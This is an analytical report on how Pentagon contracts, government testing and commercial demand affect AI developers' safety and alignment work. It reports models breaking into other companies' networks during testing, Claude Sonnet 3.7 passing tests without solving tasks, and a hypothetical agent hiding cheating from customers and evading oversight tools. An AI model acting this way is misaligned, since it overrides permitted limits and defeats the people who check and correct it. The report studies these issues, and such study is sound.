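OpenAI says that "cleared safety and alignment researchers" will be involved in its Pentagon work and will help improve the systems over time. The work could take them away from research or give them useful problems to study. If five researchers spent a fifth of their time on it, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of one full-time researcher. One good lesson about monitoring models in unfamiliar settings could be worth more than that, but nobody outside the company knows whether the work has produced one.

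OpenAI's February 27 amendment also has a section called "System Oversight". The government redacted all of it, so it could cover the company's monitoring of the model, the Pentagon's supervision of the company, or something else. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received from Google's and xAI's agreements. This is at most weak evidence that those companies agreed to less oversight, because the outlet was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

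The government's stated priorities have been inconsistent. In January, Hegseth accepted "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed. In June, NSPM-11 directed agencies to prioritize research on steerability (the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives) and controllability (the ability to monitor and correct a system). These definitions come close to describing alignment and oversight research. But the memorandum specifies no funding and ties the research to "mission requirements". An agency could comply by making a model follow military orders more closely, which would do little for the model's other users.

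Britain's AI Security Institute pays for alignment research directly. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that offered researchers grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund was worth about a tenth of the ceiling on one Pentagon agreement, but it is much better evidence of support for alignment than all four Pentagon agreements. It doesn't show that a customer can change a developer's research, because the institute is a funder, not a customer, and most of the money was for people outside the large developers.

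Government testers can also create demand for safety work without buying anything. A developer that expects them to examine its next model has a reason to fix problems beforehand. In May 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department's testing center reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

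This works best when the testers are independent of officials who want to use the models quickly. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's center were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

### Who judges the risk

The July 2025 agreements require the developers to do some safety work. All four companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of their upcoming models. Their engineers and policy experts also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants work through simulated scenarios. Google agreed to lead several seminars on "responsible AI".

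These clauses show that the Pentagon wanted to hear about risks, which is more than an ordinary software customer asks for, but they don't show how much work the companies did. A forecast could take a few experts months, or one employee could produce it in an afternoon by adapting an existing presentation. There is also no public evidence that any developer changed a model because of a forecast or an exercise.

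Khlaaf objects that the companies have a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that they have offered little evidence for their forecasts and emphasized risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during testing, she also questioned whether these developers were fit to help build guardrails. She would prefer the government to rely on independent assessments.

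Her paper with Sarah Myers West connects this objection to a history that includes the Cold War, when the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr argued that experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once a limit is set, engineers can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

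Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have taken over both setting safety thresholds and testing models against them. The thresholds are often vague, such as avoiding a "large-scale catastrophe", and the tests are general ones that have little to do with how the military will use a model. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism" and expect it to lower the standard for military systems first and for civilian infrastructure later, because each field borrows standards from the other.

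In their table of four safety levels, the lowest allows a system to fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where it is needed, and the next allows 0.1 to 1 percent. The best model in Johns and colleagues' test of military law was wrong about 5 percent of the time, so it would reach only the lowest level if every wrong answer counted as a failure. If a human reviewer caught nine out of ten of its errors, the failure rate would drop to 0.5 percent, enough for the second level. But tired or trusting reviewers might catch far fewer, so somebody has to test the model and the reviewer together on the actual task.

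One reply is that the forecasting clause is allowed under Starr's own division of labor, in which developers estimate risks and officials who answer to an elected government decide what to accept. Developers also know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so it would be foolish not to ask them. This argument supports using their forecasts as one source, but it gives little support for relying on them when the Pentagon has no way to check them.

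Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, give reasons to think the government will be able to check the AI it buys. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum, NSPM-11, makes assurance a contract term and has agencies build their own means of evaluation. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and welcomes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility. He also doubts that people will trust this White House to follow through. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, saying the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

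Third-party audits would answer more of Khlaaf's objection. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* describes an article in which Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden administration, urged Congress to make such audits mandatory. Auditors could use what developers know without having to trust their claims. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, so he isn't disinterested, but he would be unlikely to ask for mandatory audits if he only wanted to make things easier for the company.

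Khlaaf and West are right that a supplier shouldn't be the main judge of its own product. Hegseth's remark about "imperfect alignment", which came nine months after their paper, fits their prediction that an arms race would be used to justify lower standards. Their argument is weaker evidence that military contracts reduce safety work at developers, because the companies were already setting their own thresholds before these contracts and would presumably have continued without them.

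### What the government asked for after summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety testing. Meta became the third developer to disclose such a break-in, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On August 4, White House staff met with developers to review a new framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework would set the rules for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

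The framework behind this request came from the executive order of June 2. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. Models above a threshold would fall under the framework, but developers could choose whether to take part. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days. The incidents may have made companies more willing to cooperate, but they did not produce the request, because the government had already decided what to ask for.

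The tests may also miss part of what went wrong. A measure of cyber capability shows how much damage a model could do by attacking a network, but not whether it would attack one without being asked, which is closer to an alignment problem. Since the framework is secret, it could include tests for this that outsiders don't know about.

Secrecy makes the framework hard to assess. Aya Ibrahim, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objects that the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are good or who helped shape them. A columnist at Semafor thinks the government has little to hide yet because its methods are so immature, which may well be true but is hardly reassuring. The White House still hadn't released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

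Officials also pressed companies privately. Joseph Alm of the Department of Homeland Security said senior officials had been "aggressive about their engagements" with AI executives, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. He said the government had many tools for dealing with a reckless developer but wouldn't name them. At the same conference, OpenAI engineers said the company was slowing its testing and adding guardrails.

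OpenAI's response is evidence of more safety work, but it's hard to attribute that work to the government's role as a customer. A company whose models have just hacked another business has plenty of other reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and its reputation. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) provides the best hint that contracts mattered, describing technology companies pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from its policies, including those on reliability and control. The same rule covers companies that restrict the government's use of their models, so a developer could also lose contracts for adding a safeguard.

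The government may combine the roles of customer and tester. In May, the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Pentagon has relevant expertise, but a city that wants a chatbot for housing applications needs to know about different failures than an army does.

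### Commercial demand for reliability

Many commercial customers can leave quickly, so developers have a strong reason to fix failures that customers notice. This helps alignment only if alignment failures look like product defects.

Large buyers sometimes increase safety work. Programmers complained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would write code that passed the tests without solving the actual problem. In alignment research, this is a standard example of a model pursuing what its training rewarded instead of what its user wanted. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it said the new models were 65 percent less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them. This is probably the best example of commercial demand leading to alignment work, although Anthropic's researchers had other reasons to work on the problem too.

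But customers can only complain about problems they notice. Suppose a model cheats on 10 tasks out of 100 and customers notice 8 of them. If the developer fixes only 7 of those 8, the model still cheats on 3 tasks, and customers don't notice 2 of them. The product is much better, but customers may trust it more than they should. Training that relies heavily on complaints could even teach a model to cheat in ways customers don't notice, unless the developer checks separately for hidden cheating.

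Companies that use AI agents for important work may want oversight as well as reliability. A bank that lets an agent move money will want a record of every action and a way to stop the agent. Those tools could also help catch an agent that is deliberately working against its instructions, but tools built to catch mistakes may fail against an agent that tries to avoid detection. The bank has little reason to pay for tools that are harder to evade until such an agent costs it money.

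### Direction and strength of the evidence

| Kind of safety work | Likely effect of large buyers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability testing | More research where defense agencies fund it, and more work on failures that commercial customers notice; possibly less testing before military use | Good for the funded research, weak for frontier developers' own testing |
| Security | More | Good for classified systems, weak for the rest of a developer's systems |
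| Safeguards against misuse | Weaker in some government versions, stronger limits on some other users | Good for Claude Gov, moderate for limits on others, weak for the total amount of work |
| Alignment and oversight research | Unknown for defense buyers; somewhat more for commercial buyers when misbehavior is visible | No direct evidence for defense buyers, weak for commercial buyers |
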